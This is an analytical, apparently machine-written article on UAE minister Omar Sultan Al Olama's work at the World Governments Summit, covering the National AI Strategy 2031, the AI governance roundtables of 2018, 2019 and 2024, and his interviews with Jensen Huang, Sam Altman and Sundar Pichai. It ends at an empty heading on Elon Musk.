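# Omar Sultan Al Olama at the World Governments Summit: the UAE's AI minister as interviewer, convener and speaker

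## The minister, the summit and the National AI Strategy 2031

Omar Sultan Al Olama has been the United Arab Emirates' minister for artificial intelligence since October 2017. He is also a vice chair of the World Governments Summit, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and experts in Dubai. At the summit he has convened expert meetings on the governance of AI, interviewed the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and spoken for his government's AI policy. Much of that policy comes from the National AI Strategy 2031, for which he wrote the foreword.

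Most accounts of these occasions come from the summit, Emirati state media or the guests' companies. They are good evidence of who spoke and when, but weaker on what followed.

### The summit

The summit began in 2013, and documents from its early years call it the World Government Summit, in the singular. Its organisers say it has taken place every year since (World Governments Summit, 2026), but it may have missed a year. In *Guided by the vision of UAE President and Mohammed bin Rashid WGS2027*, the Dubai Media Office, the emirate's press office, counts the February 2026 meeting as the 13th edition, while annual meetings from 2013 to 2026 would make 14.

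Mohammad Al Gergawi, the UAE's minister of cabinet affairs, chairs the summit. The vice chairs are Al Olama and Ohood Al Roumi, the minister of state for government development and the future, according to the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan's *القرقاوي* (2026). A foundation led by Mohamed Al Sharhan organises the event. Because three serving ministers lead the summit, Al Olama speaks there as a government official at something very close to his government's own event.

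The Dubai Media Office reported more than 6,250 participants at the three-day summit in February 2026, including some 500 ministers, more than 700 chief executives and over 60 heads of state, heads of government or their deputies. In January the organisers had expected 35 heads of state and government, but the two figures aren't comparable because the later one includes deputies. There were more than 445 sessions, so any one conversation about AI is a small part of the programme, however famous the guest.

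The organisers have set the next edition for 1 to 3 February 2027. In late September 2026 Al Olama presented its themes and main events to diplomats from more than 100 countries at a yearly "ambassadors' retreat". At a gathering for the summit's partners the same week, he was for once the interviewee, answering questions from CNN's Becky Anderson about how the summit had taken shape behind the scenes, as reported in Al Bayan's *القمة العالمية للحكومات ترسخ شراكاتها الاستراتيجية* (2026). In November the foreign ministry and the summit's foundation briefed more than 100 ambassadors and diplomats on nominations, registration and deadlines, according to Al Bayan's *أكثر من 100 سفير ودبلوماسي يشاركون في اللقاء التنسيقي* (2026). None of these reports names a speaker for 2027.

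### Al Olama's offices

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, appointed Al Olama, then 27, minister of state for artificial intelligence in October 2017. He was the first such minister in any country, according to the World Economic Forum profile *Omar Sultan Al Olama*. In July 2020 his portfolio expanded to include the digital economy and remote work. In 2023 he also became director general of the Prime Minister's Office and of the Dubai Crown Prince's Office. He chairs the Dubai Chamber of Digital Economy and is deputy managing director of the Dubai Future Foundation.

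Al Olama took his newest post in June 2026, when the government created a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data and made him its head. The authority reports directly to the Cabinet. It takes over the work of his AI office, the telecoms regulator's digital government section and the Emirates Data Office, as the journalist Huda Ata reported in *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda*. He previously had a ministerial title and a fairly small office, and now also runs a body that drafts AI legislation and manages the government's data platforms.

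Al Olama became the summit's managing director in July 2016 and a vice chair in 2021. He was therefore already helping to run the summit in February 2017, eight months before the AI ministry existed, when Al Gergawi interviewed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, there. That interview is easily misattributed to Al Olama, who interviewed Musk at a later summit. Al Olama is the "host" of the summit's AI sessions only in the sense that he convenes meetings and interviews guests. Al Gergawi chairs the summit and also outranks Al Olama in government, since the Prime Minister's Office belongs to the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs.

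### From announcement to document

The strategy has two starting dates, which official accounts tend to conflate. In October 2017, the month of Al Olama's appointment, the government launched the UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence. The UAE Government (2024) describes it on its portal as a plan with five themes that opens a "post-mobile government phase".

The text with eight objectives, the UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*, came later. It refers to a summer camp and a United Nations data forum of 2018 as past events and to the summit of February 2019 as still in preparation, so drafting must have finished around the end of 2018. Gulf News' *Cabinet clears 10-year artificial intelligence strategy* reports that the Cabinet launched the strategy at a Sunday meeting under Sheikh Mohammed. The meeting probably took place in April 2019.

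Yet a 2026 Cabinet announcement, in the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, dates the launch of the "Strategy 2031" to 2017. The difference matters when checking promises against results, because most of the detailed promises had not yet been written in 2017.

### The eight objectives

Even the headline goal wavers a little. In the executive summary the UAE is to become "the world leader in AI by 2031"; in the foreword it is to be one of the leading nations. The drafters add that they do not seek leadership in every technology, only in fields where the country has some advantage to start from. The objectives, with the main measures under each, are these:

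1. Build a reputation as an AI destination. The government plans a brand, "UAI", with a seal of approval for safe and ethical AI companies and products.
2. Increase the country's competitive assets in priority sectors by deploying AI. The sectors are energy, transport, tourism, healthcare and cybersecurity, and the government will fund or broker pilot projects in them.
3. Develop a "fertile ecosystem" for AI, with a start-up accelerator and incentives for foreign firms.
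4. Adopt AI across customer services to improve lives and government.
5. Attract and train talent for the jobs that AI makes possible. All senior government leaders are to receive AI training.
6. Bring leading researchers to work with the target industries. The UAE ranked 35th in the world for research investment, and the drafters propose a "virtual" national institute and a programme of visiting thinkers.
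7. Provide the data and infrastructure that a test bed for AI needs. The UAE then had 537 open government datasets, against 1,280 in Turkey and over 10,000 in Canada.
8. Ensure strong governance and effective regulation.

The National AI Strategy 2031 has eight objectives, seven of them about growth, skills and adoption. It also says that the first, building the UAE's reputation in AI, depends heavily on the other seven.

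The document predates the large language models that most people now mean by AI. Its examples are customer-service chatbots, cameras that spot tired drivers and software that finds tuberculosis in X-rays. It does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities; the drafters wanted to avoid "abstract or implausible science fiction". It also contains nothing about open-source models, which developers publish for others to run and adapt. The openness in objective 7 refers to data. The plan only partly covers sovereign AI, meaning a country's control of its own data, computing infrastructure and AI models. It has a good deal on data but almost nothing on computing power.

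### What the objective on governance commits the government to

Objective 8 addresses the difficulty any government has in ensuring that AI developers work safely and ethically when research moves so fast. The UAE says it can contribute practical experience to a field where others have offered principles. Ministries will run AI pilots under objectives 2 and 4, and the problems officials see in them will inform the guidelines. The National AI Strategy 2031 says the government will also test governance frameworks in industry pilots. It counts the state's ownership of much of the commercial sector as an advantage, because the government can try out rules, training and products together.

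This approach resembles a regulatory sandbox, a contained setting in which a government lets people try a technology under supervision before it writes general rules, though the strategy does not use the term. As with a sandbox, the appeal is that the rules will fit real systems. The difficulty is that the government supervising the pilots also pays for many of them and wants them to succeed, and the strategy does not provide for an independent evaluator.

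The first concrete measure under the objective is a national governance review. The UAE Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain Council, which has members from all seven emirates, is to examine how the country handles data management, ethics and cybersecurity, and to study foreign legislation and global risks from AI. The council also oversees the whole strategy, though Gulf News calls the overseer the Emirates Council for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Transactions, apparently a different translation of the same name. The strategy draws on three advisory models: an AI committee that the White House set up in 2016, an inquiry by a Californian state commission and France's AI ethics committee.

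Abroad, the plan is to hold a second expert roundtable on AI governance at the 2019 summit and then to turn the roundtables into a permanent intergovernmental panel on AI. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, had called in March 2018 for an "IPCC for Artificial Intelligence", after the UN panel that assesses climate science, and Al Olama's office wanted to build it with France and others. The UAE Government hoped that such a body would help give future regulation a "more tangible and enforceable" footing. The climate panel is an imperfect model for this, because it reviews evidence and cannot enforce anything.

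The objective with "regulation" in its title contains little regulation. It includes no bill, no regulator with powers of inspection and no list of forbidden or high-risk uses. The nearest thing to a standard for companies is the UAI seal, which is part of the branding under objective 1 and is not compulsory. This is unsurprising, since few governments had done more by 2018 and the drafters also wanted a legal environment that supports innovation. As a result, the strategy gave Al Olama a mandate to review and convene but hardly any rules to defend.

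### What the AED 335 billion measures

The strategy's best-known number is AED 335 billion, about 91 billion US dollars. The foreword describes it as "extra growth" that the plan could generate, which a reader could easily take for a forecast.

The strategy's estimate that automation could add AED 335 billion, or 26%, to the UAE's output is an upper limit. The drafters used the national accounts to calculate how much more each industry could produce if it automated everything that the technology of about 2018 allowed. They used the breakdown by industry to help choose the priority sectors. The possible AED 136 billion in services and trade supported the choice of tourism, and the AED 91 billion in resources and utilities supported the choice of energy. The estimate has no timeline and does not separate the strategy's effects from what companies would do anyway. It also does not account for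 what the systems of 2026 could add.

The same chapter cites a PwC estimate that is easily confused with the AED 335 billion figure. PwC had estimated that AI would contribute AED 353 billion to the UAE's GDP by 2030, or 13.6% of it. The National AI Strategy 2031 calls the similarity "almost a coincidence", since PwC worked from yearly productivity growth. The percentages show how much the methods differ, because they imply an economy of about AED 1.3 trillion if AED 335 billion is 26% of it, and about AED 2.6 trillion if AED 353 billion is 13.6%.

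Full automation would also disrupt employment, which the National AI Strategy 2031 discusses separately under objective 5. Drawing on a McKinsey study commissioned by the 2018 summit, the strategy reports that machines could take over around 43% of work activities in the UAE. Automation might affect almost 300,000 jobs in government and administrative services, about 125,000 of them held by UAE nationals. The strategy cautions that these estimates could be wrong, partly because they are based on American job descriptions.

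### The strategy at the summit, and progress since

According to the UAE Government, the UAE announced the key elements of the strategy at the February 2018 summit, before the document was published and four months after Al Olama took office: a welcoming destination for AI developers, new education programmes and a push for good governance. Only one statement is attributed to Al Olama, who is identified by his title, minister of state for artificial intelligence. He announced that the UAE intended to produce world-class AI talent. The strategy plans to do this by giving extra training to a third of the country's science and engineering graduates, or 2,000 students a year, but it is not clear whether that target was part of the speech. The 2018 announcement was an outline, and the strategy's foreword says the government added much of the remaining detail afterwards.

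More than 5,000 residents received training in the basics of AI around the 2018 summer camp. Al Olama's office also paid for research on the tuberculosis software, which went into a pilot that year. Both of these early results came before the Cabinet launched the strategy, so they reflect the office's first year more than the plan.

There is less evidence on the later years. *UAE National Strategy for AI* (2025), an OECD database entry, lists the plan as active but not evaluated, and names the UAE AI Office as responsible for both writing it and carrying it out. The UAE's national contact point supplied the entry, and an OECD analyst updated it in December 2025, when the plan had been in force for more than six years. Without an evaluation, nobody can say how much of the AED 335 billion has appeared, or how much of it the strategy brought about.

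The government has since set more specific targets. In April 2026 it announced that half of its sectors and services would move within two years to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. A programme to train 80,000 government employees to use such tools followed, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. These targets address objectives 4 and 5 and, unlike most of the strategy, have a deadline. Al Gergawi, not Al Olama, chairs the taskforce in charge.

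Al Olama remains in charge of the strategy. The authority he has chaired since June 2026 will "develop and lead the national AI strategy", according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority*. The authority has also absorbed the office that the OECD lists as responsible, so any evaluation from inside the government will probably come from it.

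## The roundtables on AI governance in 2018, 2019 and 2024

The first expert roundtable on AI governance met in 2018, before the National AI Strategy 2031 promised a second. Al Olama convened the second in 2019 and a smaller meeting under another name in 2024. The first two meetings brought together researchers, officials and civil society groups to look for rules that many countries could share. Most participants in the third were ministers and technology executives, who were wary of new rules.

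### 2018: a closed meeting before the summit

The first Global Governance of AI Roundtable was a one-day meeting on 10 February 2018, just before the summit opened. Almost 100 people from more than 20 countries took part, according to The Future Society's *UAE Hosts World's First International Forum on Global Governance of AI* (2018). The Future Society, a think tank then based at the Harvard Kennedy School, wrote there that the UAE had invited it to help organise the meeting. It claimed a larger role in a workshop proposal for the Internet Governance Forum (2018), a UN meeting on internet policy, writing that it had led the organisation of the roundtable on a commission from Al Olama and that more than 100 experts had come.

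The organisers closed the meeting to the public but let in the technology site Futurism, which counted "over 50" participants and mostly quoted them without names. Zawya's *Artificial Intelligence can be a driver of job growth* (2018) reports that Futurism's chief executive moderated a panel at the same summit, so the site had some ties to the event. But its articles hardly read as publicity, because they describe so much frustration among the participants.

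Al Olama opened by telling participants that the day was "going to change history". According to Futurism, he added that the last threat of this size had led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, and that the stakes were now higher. The comparison is slightly odd for a meeting on governance, because the Manhattan Project was a race to build the weapon. His audience included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, managers from Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon and OpenAI, and officials from countries including France, Canada, Russia and Singapore.

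The sharpest disagreement was over values. One panellist held that ethics is the same everywhere, since nobody thinks killing is good. Others replied that countries disagree about privacy, the rights of women and minorities, and even the value of a human life. Another suggestion was to start with regional codes and look for what they had in common. Someone asked whether a group that was "mostly all western" could speak for the world. Futurism reported that several speakers thought it too early for a single global body and wanted more international cooperation in the meantime.

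The participants agreed more about bans, which they thought would push research out of sight. They wanted governments to fund the most useful and least risky work and to invest enough in AI to keep up with companies. One speaker recommended that governments appoint an AI minister, as the UAE had; others asked whether a minister of DNA would come next. One participant argued for complete open access to AI, to put everyone on an equal footing. Others objected that this would also help malicious users, and Futurism reports a suggestion that governments open up only specific things.

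The organisers summarised all this in a report. Its main points appear in an overview for the following year's guests, which Javier Juárez Mojica, a commissioner at Mexico's telecoms regulator, attached to his report on the trip (Juárez Mojica, 2019). The organisers proposed a system in four layers, starting with central values such as equal rights and dignity, followed by general ethical principles, then laws and norms, and finally technical standards and codes of practice. They also favoured regulatory sandboxes, government-sponsored evaluations of AI systems, and data exchanges that would let people control how others use their data.

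The layers partly avoid the dispute over values, because two countries can adopt the same technical standard for different reasons. They don't settle who may choose the central values, which the organisers listed as a question they still had to understand.

Three researchers also spoke about AI on the summit's public stage that week. Roman Yampolskiy discussed how governments could confine superintelligent systems, which are AI systems radically smarter than people. Russell, in a talk on cities, warned of overconfidence in models and of "progressive enfeeblement", according to TradeArabia's *AI's opportunities, limitations in focus at summit* (2018). Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, said such AI could wipe out humanity but that governments could do little about it yet, apart from funding more research. Saudi Gazette's *The Future of superintelligence Is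 far from Clear, says futurist* (2018) quotes him as saying it was "still too early really" for them to get involved in a big way. Al Olama had spoken with far more urgency when he opened the roundtable three days earlier.

### 2019: fourteen expert groups and a "CERN for AI"

The second roundtable, on 10 February 2019, had about 250 participants and involved much more preparation than the first. The organisers wanted "more implementable" proposals than the year before. They set 14 topics, assigned each guest to four of them, drafted background papers and planned two rounds of calls over the winter. The market researcher Daniel Faggella recalled in Emerj (2019) that the guests in Dubai split into dozens of tables for sessions of about an hour each. He credited The Future Society and the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards, with organising the event.

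The subjects varied. At one of Juárez Mojica's tables, participants compared standards that regulators impose with standards that engineers and companies develop and regulators later adopt. At another, they discussed who should pay for the landing sites and traffic control that civilian drones need. He suggested a licence fee, like the one phone companies pay for radio spectrum. Sarah Dillon of Cambridge was to chair a group on the stories different cultures tell about AI, according to the Cambridge Faculty of English's *Dr Sarah Dillon to Chair Expert Group on Narratives of Artificial Intelligence*.

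One of the 14 topics was the governance of AGI development, which the UAE's strategy, written at about the same time, does not mention. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, chaired the session that Faggella attended. Faggella thought AGI was still not a main concern in AI policy but was "on the map".

In *Takeaways from the World Government Summit 2019*, Marek Havrda (2019), policy director at the AI company GoodAI, called for a collaborative effort to build AGI, a "CERN for AI", after the European laboratory where many countries share the cost of particle physics. The best researchers would work together, and the project could have the highest possible security. He added that private developers would need incentives to join. Meanwhile, governments, the public, NGOs and businesses would work out how to share AGI's benefits,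 perhaps through a separate body.

The idea's weak point is incentives. CERN doesn't have to persuade companies to give up a product, because nobody sells the particles it finds. Members of an AGI project would have to hand over what they hope will be their most valuable asset. The project would also put a great deal of power in one institution, so who controls it would matter even more than who shares the profits. Havrda listed the idea among his takeaways and didn't say how many others supported it, so it can't be treated as the roundtable's position.

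His own subcommittee, on gradual economic and social change, had more modest ideas. It suggested a "tax on attention", which companies would pay according to how much time users spend on their services. It also suggested requiring a human in some personal services, as a consumer safety rule that would also slow job losses.

The World Government Summit's *Governance of A.I. Roundtable* described the roundtable as developing a "multilayered AI governance framework, with international legitimacy". That legitimacy would have had to come from governments adopting the framework, since the 250 guests were experts and not national delegations. An official report on the 2019 discussions is hard to find, if the organisers published one, so the participants' accounts are the main evidence of what people proposed.

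The results of two other meetings that week are easy to confuse with the roundtable's. On 9 February, Al Olama spoke after a session on a "global data commons", a shared pool of data for AI. Emirates 24/7 (2019) reported that the UAE had "led the development" of a data-sharing platform there, but the session was a discussion of some 35 position papers, many of them about why such a platform is hard to build. Al Olama was more careful, saying that how people collect, handle and use data had emerged as a common policy issue. AI Commons, a project to make AI available for solving public problems, later listed the session among its early steps.

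The other meeting mattered more. An expert group of the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, met in Dubai on 8 and 9 February and finished its recommendations on AI, as noted in the Internet Governance Forum's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Juárez Mojica helped lead the subgroup that wrote the group's definition of AI. The group's work informed the OECD AI Principles, which ministers adopted on 22 May 2019. The meeting was on the summit's programme, but the OECD had formed the group in 2018 for its own purposes. Al Olama's roundtable therefore contributed little to the week's most influential text beyond some shared participants.

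### 2024: ministers and chief executives

Al Olama's office wrote up the 2024 roundtable in a white paper, the UAE AI Office's *Towards a Future of Responsible AI*, which doesn't mention the 2018 and 2019 meetings. Al Olama signed the foreword, but the paper attributes most of its arguments to "delegates" or "the Assembly", so they aren't evidence of his own views. The paper summarises a conversation, although the office presented it on publication as a "scientific study", according to Al Jundi's *Scientific study reimagines future of services in era of AI*. Its figure of 15% for the accuracy of AI in diagnosing children, for example, has no source beyond the discussion.

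The foreword says that experts from "government, academia, industry, and NGOs" came. The delegate list has 33 names under two headings, "Government" and "Private Sector". It includes academics, such as Eric Xing, the president of Abu Dhabi's AI university, but names no NGO. The closest is Lucas Joppa, an investment manager also listed as a "conservation philanthropist". The World Government Summit's *Towards a Future of Responsible AI Roundtable* lists 35 speakers, adding three names to the delegate list and omitting one, and names no NGO either.

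The guests included Alexander Karp of the data company Palantir, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who argued publicly for sovereign AI at the same summit. Many had a commercial interest in what the group later favoured. Meta publishes models for others to adapt, and so does the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, whose chief executive also took part. This doesn't make their arguments wrong, but nobody on the list represented the people most likely to object.

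### Regulating uses and not inputs

The delegates began with explainability, the ability to say why an AI system gave a particular answer. They wanted tools that let users ask which facts a prediction was based on. Some said the only available answer was nearly always that developers had used a particular training dataset, and that a different dataset might have led to a different prediction.

To show why, delegates compared a language model to a chess player. A chess player chooses among about 30 possible moves, while the model ranks about 30,000 possible next words or word fragments before choosing one. If a user asks the model to explain its answer, it generates more text in the same way, and that explanation may have little to do with how it produced the first answer.

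The delegates therefore concluded that "legislation for use is more practicable than legislation at the input level". Lawmakers can't sensibly require developers to trace each answer back to the training data if nobody knows how, but they can regulate how a hospital or bank uses the system. The UAE AI Office adds that existing legal frameworks should provide the guardrails and that governments shouldn't legislate for "low or non-existing risk".

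This is a reasonable argument against requiring developers to explain every answer a model gives, but a government could still require them to test the model, document its training data or report accidents. The EU's AI Act, for example, mostly sorts systems by the risk of their use, but it also makes developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training data. The UAE government's own foreign policy on AI stresses transparency and "checkpoints within AI tools", which sounds like a demand on how companies build those tools.

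Several of the delegates' own examples also concern inputs. They complained that doctors used medical models on children after developers had trained those models on adult men, and that language models are trained on so little Spanish. They also said it was absolutely necessary for people to be able to trace decisions to raw data, but admitted that language models don't allow this. Enforcing that requirement would keep such models out of many important decisions, which the drafters don't discuss.

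### "Nothing to fear"

The delegates' "consistent message" was that there was nothing to fear from AI, because of its limited ability to deal with the real world. Language models were said to be "unable to reason and plan", to lack common sense and a lasting memory, and not to understand the physical world. LeCun had long made these points in public, though the white paper doesn't name the speaker.

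The claim about reasoning and planning no longer holds. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. METR, an independent evaluator, has found that models succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person several hours. These tests were done on computers, so they are weaker evidence of how well models reason and plan in the physical world. The delegates' point about traceability has held up better, because a model that produces a correct proof may still be unable to explain truthfully how it reached the answer.

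Even in 2024, the reassurance had a more basic problem, because it rested on weaknesses in the models that the same delegates expected to see significantly reduced within five years. They also recommended the next generation of AI as the best defence against the faults of the current one. If AI is safe because it can't plan, that reason no longer applies once it can, and the white paper offers little in its place beyond the expectation that future AI will be more reliable.

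The summit's programme has since become more cautious. At its AI Forum in February 2026, technology leaders discussed guardrails and human oversight for AI agents, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's distinctive AI approach* (2026).

### Linux and open-source models

The delegates reasoned that if lawmakers can't regulate inputs, developers can at least publish them. Open-source models would give transparency about how developers build AI, which was "as much as we can hope for" with current technology. Delegates also thought open models would save resources, because the world wouldn't need a hundred foundation models (large general models that developers adapt for particular tasks) if people could adapt a few open ones, for instance to each of India's regional languages.

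Their main example was Linux, the open-source operating system behind Android phones, mobile phone towers and much of the internet. They said that no government regulates Linux as such, and that nobody has sued its creator, Linus Torvalds, over its bugs. Linux is still safe and reliable, they argued, and AI "could - and perhaps should" operate on the same basis.

The comparison with Linux fails because open AI models are much less transparent than the delegates claimed. A programmer can read Linux's source code, find the lines that cause a fault and correct them. An open AI model usually consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that anyone can download and run. Reading the weights doesn't explain why the model gave a particular answer, as the delegates' own account of language models implies. The weights don't disclose the training data either, and many developers who publish weights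 keep the data private. Openness still lets outsiders test and adapt a model, which is valuable.

Fixing a published model also differs from fixing Linux, whose users want to install security fixes. If a model turns out to be good at helping criminals, they will keep the old copy. Participants raised the danger of malicious users in 2018, and the 2024 delegates worried about "bad actors" in general, but the white paper doesn't apply this concern to open models. The Linux example does support regulating uses, because a car has to meet safety rules whatever software it runs.

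The UAE AI Office also announced that the UAE would hold a "head-of-state discussion" with other nations on open-source AI. The office gave no date and didn't name the other nations, and it isn't clear whether the discussion has taken place.

### Regulatory arbitrage and a global ethical code

Delegates also argued that heavy regulation would lead to "regulatory arbitrage", in which developers move to the countries with the fewest rules, while people with bad intentions ignore the rules. They suggested a "digital trust" industry that would verify models and measure their risks. One start-up delegate, however, wanted regulations on engineers, and the group discussed protection for whistleblowers.

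Companies may relocate to avoid strict rules, but a government can still regulate what they sell in its market, wherever they built it, as the EU does. The risk of relocation is also a reason for countries to agree on common rules, so it counts against strict national laws more than against regulation in general. The UAE has a stake in this debate, because its strategy aims to attract foreign AI firms and a country with light rules might gain if they move.

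To address fragmentation, the delegates proposed a global ethical code. International bodies such as the UN, UNESCO and the G20 would help shape it, and countries would apply it through existing laws. Delegates called the UAE an "ideal" convener. They also noted that about 160 sets of ethical guidelines for AI already existed, so it is hard to see what another would add. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025) lists several international efforts, including the OECD's principles, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation and the Council of Europe's work on a binding treaty, and finds them inconsistent with one another. The white paper contains no draft of the code and no method for choosing between countries' values, a problem the 2018 participants had been unable to solve. A voluntary code also wouldn't stop developers from moving to escape a country's laws, since they could ignore the code wherever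 they were.

The UAE once hoped, in its strategy, to build a permanent panel from the roundtables, and the UN has since gone further towards one. A UN scientific panel of 40 experts prepared a report for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN held on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the ITU, the UN's telecoms agency. Aletihad (2026) reported that a second session will follow in New York in 2027.

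## His public interviews with technology leaders, 2018 to 2026

Al Olama's interviews on the summit's public stage are easier to assess than the roundtables, where it is hard to tell who was behind most of the proposals. In the interviews, one or two named guests answer him in front of an audience. The two most important, with Jensen Huang and Sam Altman in 2024, have machine transcripts. For the others, the main evidence is press releases and news reports, which tend to leave out his questions.

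In February 2018 he moderated a session called "Can We Govern AI?" with Sebastian Thrun, a pioneer of self-driving cars who had co-founded the online education company Udacity. According to the summit's press release on Zawya, Thrun suggested that education, Udacity's own business, was the best way for governments to deal with AI. This barely answers the session's question, because education may prepare people for AI but doesn't restrain anyone who builds or sells it.

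### Jensen Huang and sovereign AI, 2024

Al Olama interviewed Huang, the head of Nvidia, on 12 February 2024. Nvidia dominates the market for GPUs, the chips that developers use to train and run large AI models. Al Olama first asked how many GPUs $7 trillion would buy, a joke about the sum Altman was reportedly trying to raise for a chip venture. He then asked how governments should plan their computing capacity.

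Huang answered with an argument for sovereign AI. In the transcript, Coconote's *Lecture Notes*, he says a country's data "codifies your culture", along with its history and common sense. He argues that the country owns this data, so it should refine it into its own "national intelligence" rather than let others do it. For this it needs data centres, just as it needs farms to produce food. Huang said data centres were not very expensive or very hard to build, because the computers were available off the shelf.

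"We completely subscribe to that vision," Al Olama replied, adding that this was why the UAE was "moving aggressively" on language models and computing power. The National AI Strategy 2031 contained almost nothing about computing power, so the government's idea of what it needed had changed a good deal in five years.

Huang's argument is strongest on language and dependence. A foreign company may have little reason to make its model good at Gulf Arabic, and a government that relies on a foreign service could lose it in a dispute. But a country can own its data without owning the machines that process it. It can rent computing power under a contract that protects the data, or adapt an open-source model, for far less than building everything would cost. Buying Nvidia's chips also makes a country dependent on the US government, which controls their export.

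National models don't always turn out well, either. People who spoke anonymously to DW (2026) called the results from Jais, an Arabic model developed in the UAE, "surprisingly poor". Independent researchers said the performance of K2 Think, a later Emirati model, was overstated.

Al Olama asked whether the need for constant investment would divide the world into haves and have-nots, and said he would be surprised if Huang's answer was no. Huang replied that computing for AI had improved a million-fold in ten years without a matching rise in cost, which had "democratized" it. That makes a given amount of computing cheaper but doesn't narrow the gap, because rich countries can use the same savings to buy far more. Al Olama then asked which single application Huang would choose if he were president of a poor country. Huang chose infrastructure, followed by a language model trained on the country's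 own data.

Al Olama said that governments regulate particular uses of electricity, not electricity as a discovery, and asked Huang to name one use of AI that governments should regulate against. Huang didn't name one, but said that governments already regulate aircraft, cars and medicine and should extend those rules to AI. This would work for a system built into a car, but no single industry's regulator is responsible for a general model that people use for many purposes.

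Huang also complained that "some interests" wanted to frighten people into leaving AI to them. He preferred open-source models and called Meta's Llama 2 the most important event of the previous year. Someone on stage, presumably Al Olama, added "Or Falcon", referring to Abu Dhabi's open model.

The Circuit's article *Jensen Huang* described Huang's appearance as a "strong sales pitch" to the minister. The UAE was already buying from Nvidia. According to Nvidia, Moro Hub, a subsidiary of Dubai's state electricity and water authority, announced the same day that it had agreed to build a data centre with the company. Huang may be right that countries need their own infrastructure, but buyers should get a second opinion on his assurance that it is "not that costly".

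### Sam Altman's three proposals, 2024

Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke by video the next morning. Al Olama opened by saying that he too was looking to raise $7 trillion, if Altman was interested in joining. *Sam Altman says the UAE could become a 'regulatory sandbox' for AI* (Newman, 2024) reported that Altman was courting investors in the Middle East at the time, and The Circuit's *Sam Altman* said the UAE was reportedly among them. Al Olama didn't return to Altman's fundraising after the joke.

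Al Olama based his best question on *Freaky Friday*, a film in which two people swap bodies. He asked Altman which one regulatory decision he would take if he woke up as the UAE's AI minister. In the transcript, *Societal Misalignments Worse Than Killer Robots?* (2024), Altman first proposes a regulatory sandbox, because he thinks it very hard to get all the rules right "in a vacuum". Al Olama replies that the UAE already has such a platform, the RegLab, but that it isn't yet "truly global" and should take on a specific use of AI. Newman reported that Altman saw the UAE as the world's sandbox, but in the transcript Al Olama, not Altman, brings up global reach.

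A sandbox is good at catching reversible mistakes that show up early in a small trial. But Altman told Al Olama that his main fear was "very subtle societal misalignments", which worried him more than killer robots. In this scenario, AI systems spread through society and things go horribly wrong without any ill intention. A small trial could easily miss harm that appears only once millions of people use a system.

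Altman then asked to change his answer. He said the world would at some point need an IAEA-style body for the most powerful systems, and that countries would have to decide what audits and safety measures to require before anyone deployed a superintelligence. He thought the UAE was well placed to lead the discussions.

The International Atomic Energy Agency is only a partial model for this. Its inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, while national regulators decide whether a reactor may operate. A body that could hold back an AI system until it passed an audit would need a power the agency doesn't have. AI inspectors would also have a harder job than nuclear inspectors, who can weigh uranium, because there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is.

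Such a body could both help and hurt OpenAI commercially. Expensive audits might keep smaller rivals out, which is similar to what Huang had complained about the day before. But OpenAI would also be audited first, since it is one of the few companies building systems of that kind.

Altman's third proposal was for the UAE to host a one-day conference to "brainstorm" about the global system. "Consider it done," said Al Olama. "We'll do it." Altman said he would love to come. In the transcript, the proposed guests are "leaders from around the world", but Abdulla (2024), in *Dubai*, calls them "experts". The difference matters because the UAE had already held two large meetings of experts, whereas leaders could have made commitments for their governments.

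It is unclear whether the conference took place. After that year's roundtable, Al Olama's office promised a discussion among heads of state, but it was to be about open-source AI, not the most powerful systems. No IAEA-style body has been created. The UN's dialogue on AI governance in July 2026 let governments talk but had no power to inspect or restrict AI systems.

The interview had already shown part of the difficulty. Altman said that the world had plenty of conferences and policy papers and would need an action plan within a few years. When Al Olama asked what that would take, Altman answered that it wasn't for OpenAI to say. A company shouldn't write its own rules, but the person who knew the systems best said very little about what the plan would require.

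The Associated Press also reported (Newsday, 2024) that the conversation "touched on none of the local concerns", among them the UAE's tight control of speech and the spying allegations against G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that was one of OpenAI's partners.

Business between the two sides has moved faster than governance. In May 2025 OpenAI and Nvidia joined G42 and others in announcing Stargate UAE, a large data centre in Abu Dhabi. When Al Olama asked whether OpenAI would release its older models, Altman told him to expect more open-source releases over time. OpenAI followed through in August 2025, publishing two language models for anyone to download.

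### Sundar Pichai, 2025

Al Olama interviewed Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, by video in February 2025, almost certainly on Wednesday 12 February. Gulf News' *Day 2 WGS* and the summit's press release both give that date, but a Google release in The BrandBerries' *Highlights From Google & Alphabet CEO, Sundar Pichai's Fireside Chat* (2025) gives the day as Tuesday.

The World Governments Summit's press release *Google CEO highlights AI role, quantum breakthroughs in shaping future* (2025) attributes to Pichai four priorities for governments: building infrastructure, training workers, opening public data for use in AI, and writing "forward-thinking" regulation. The first three would help Google, which sells cloud computing and AI services. Pichai also wanted global standards against deepfakes and misinformation, but thought it too early for strict rules on quantum computing.

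Pichai's most useful recommendation was that governments should learn to assess the risks of AI themselves. Without that ability, officials have to rely on what companies tell them, including in a sandbox. The press release doesn't cover how he thought governments should acquire it. The excerpts in Google's *World Governments Summit in Dubai* cover the company's culture and long-term bets but not governance.

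### Elon Musk and the Dubai Loop, 2025

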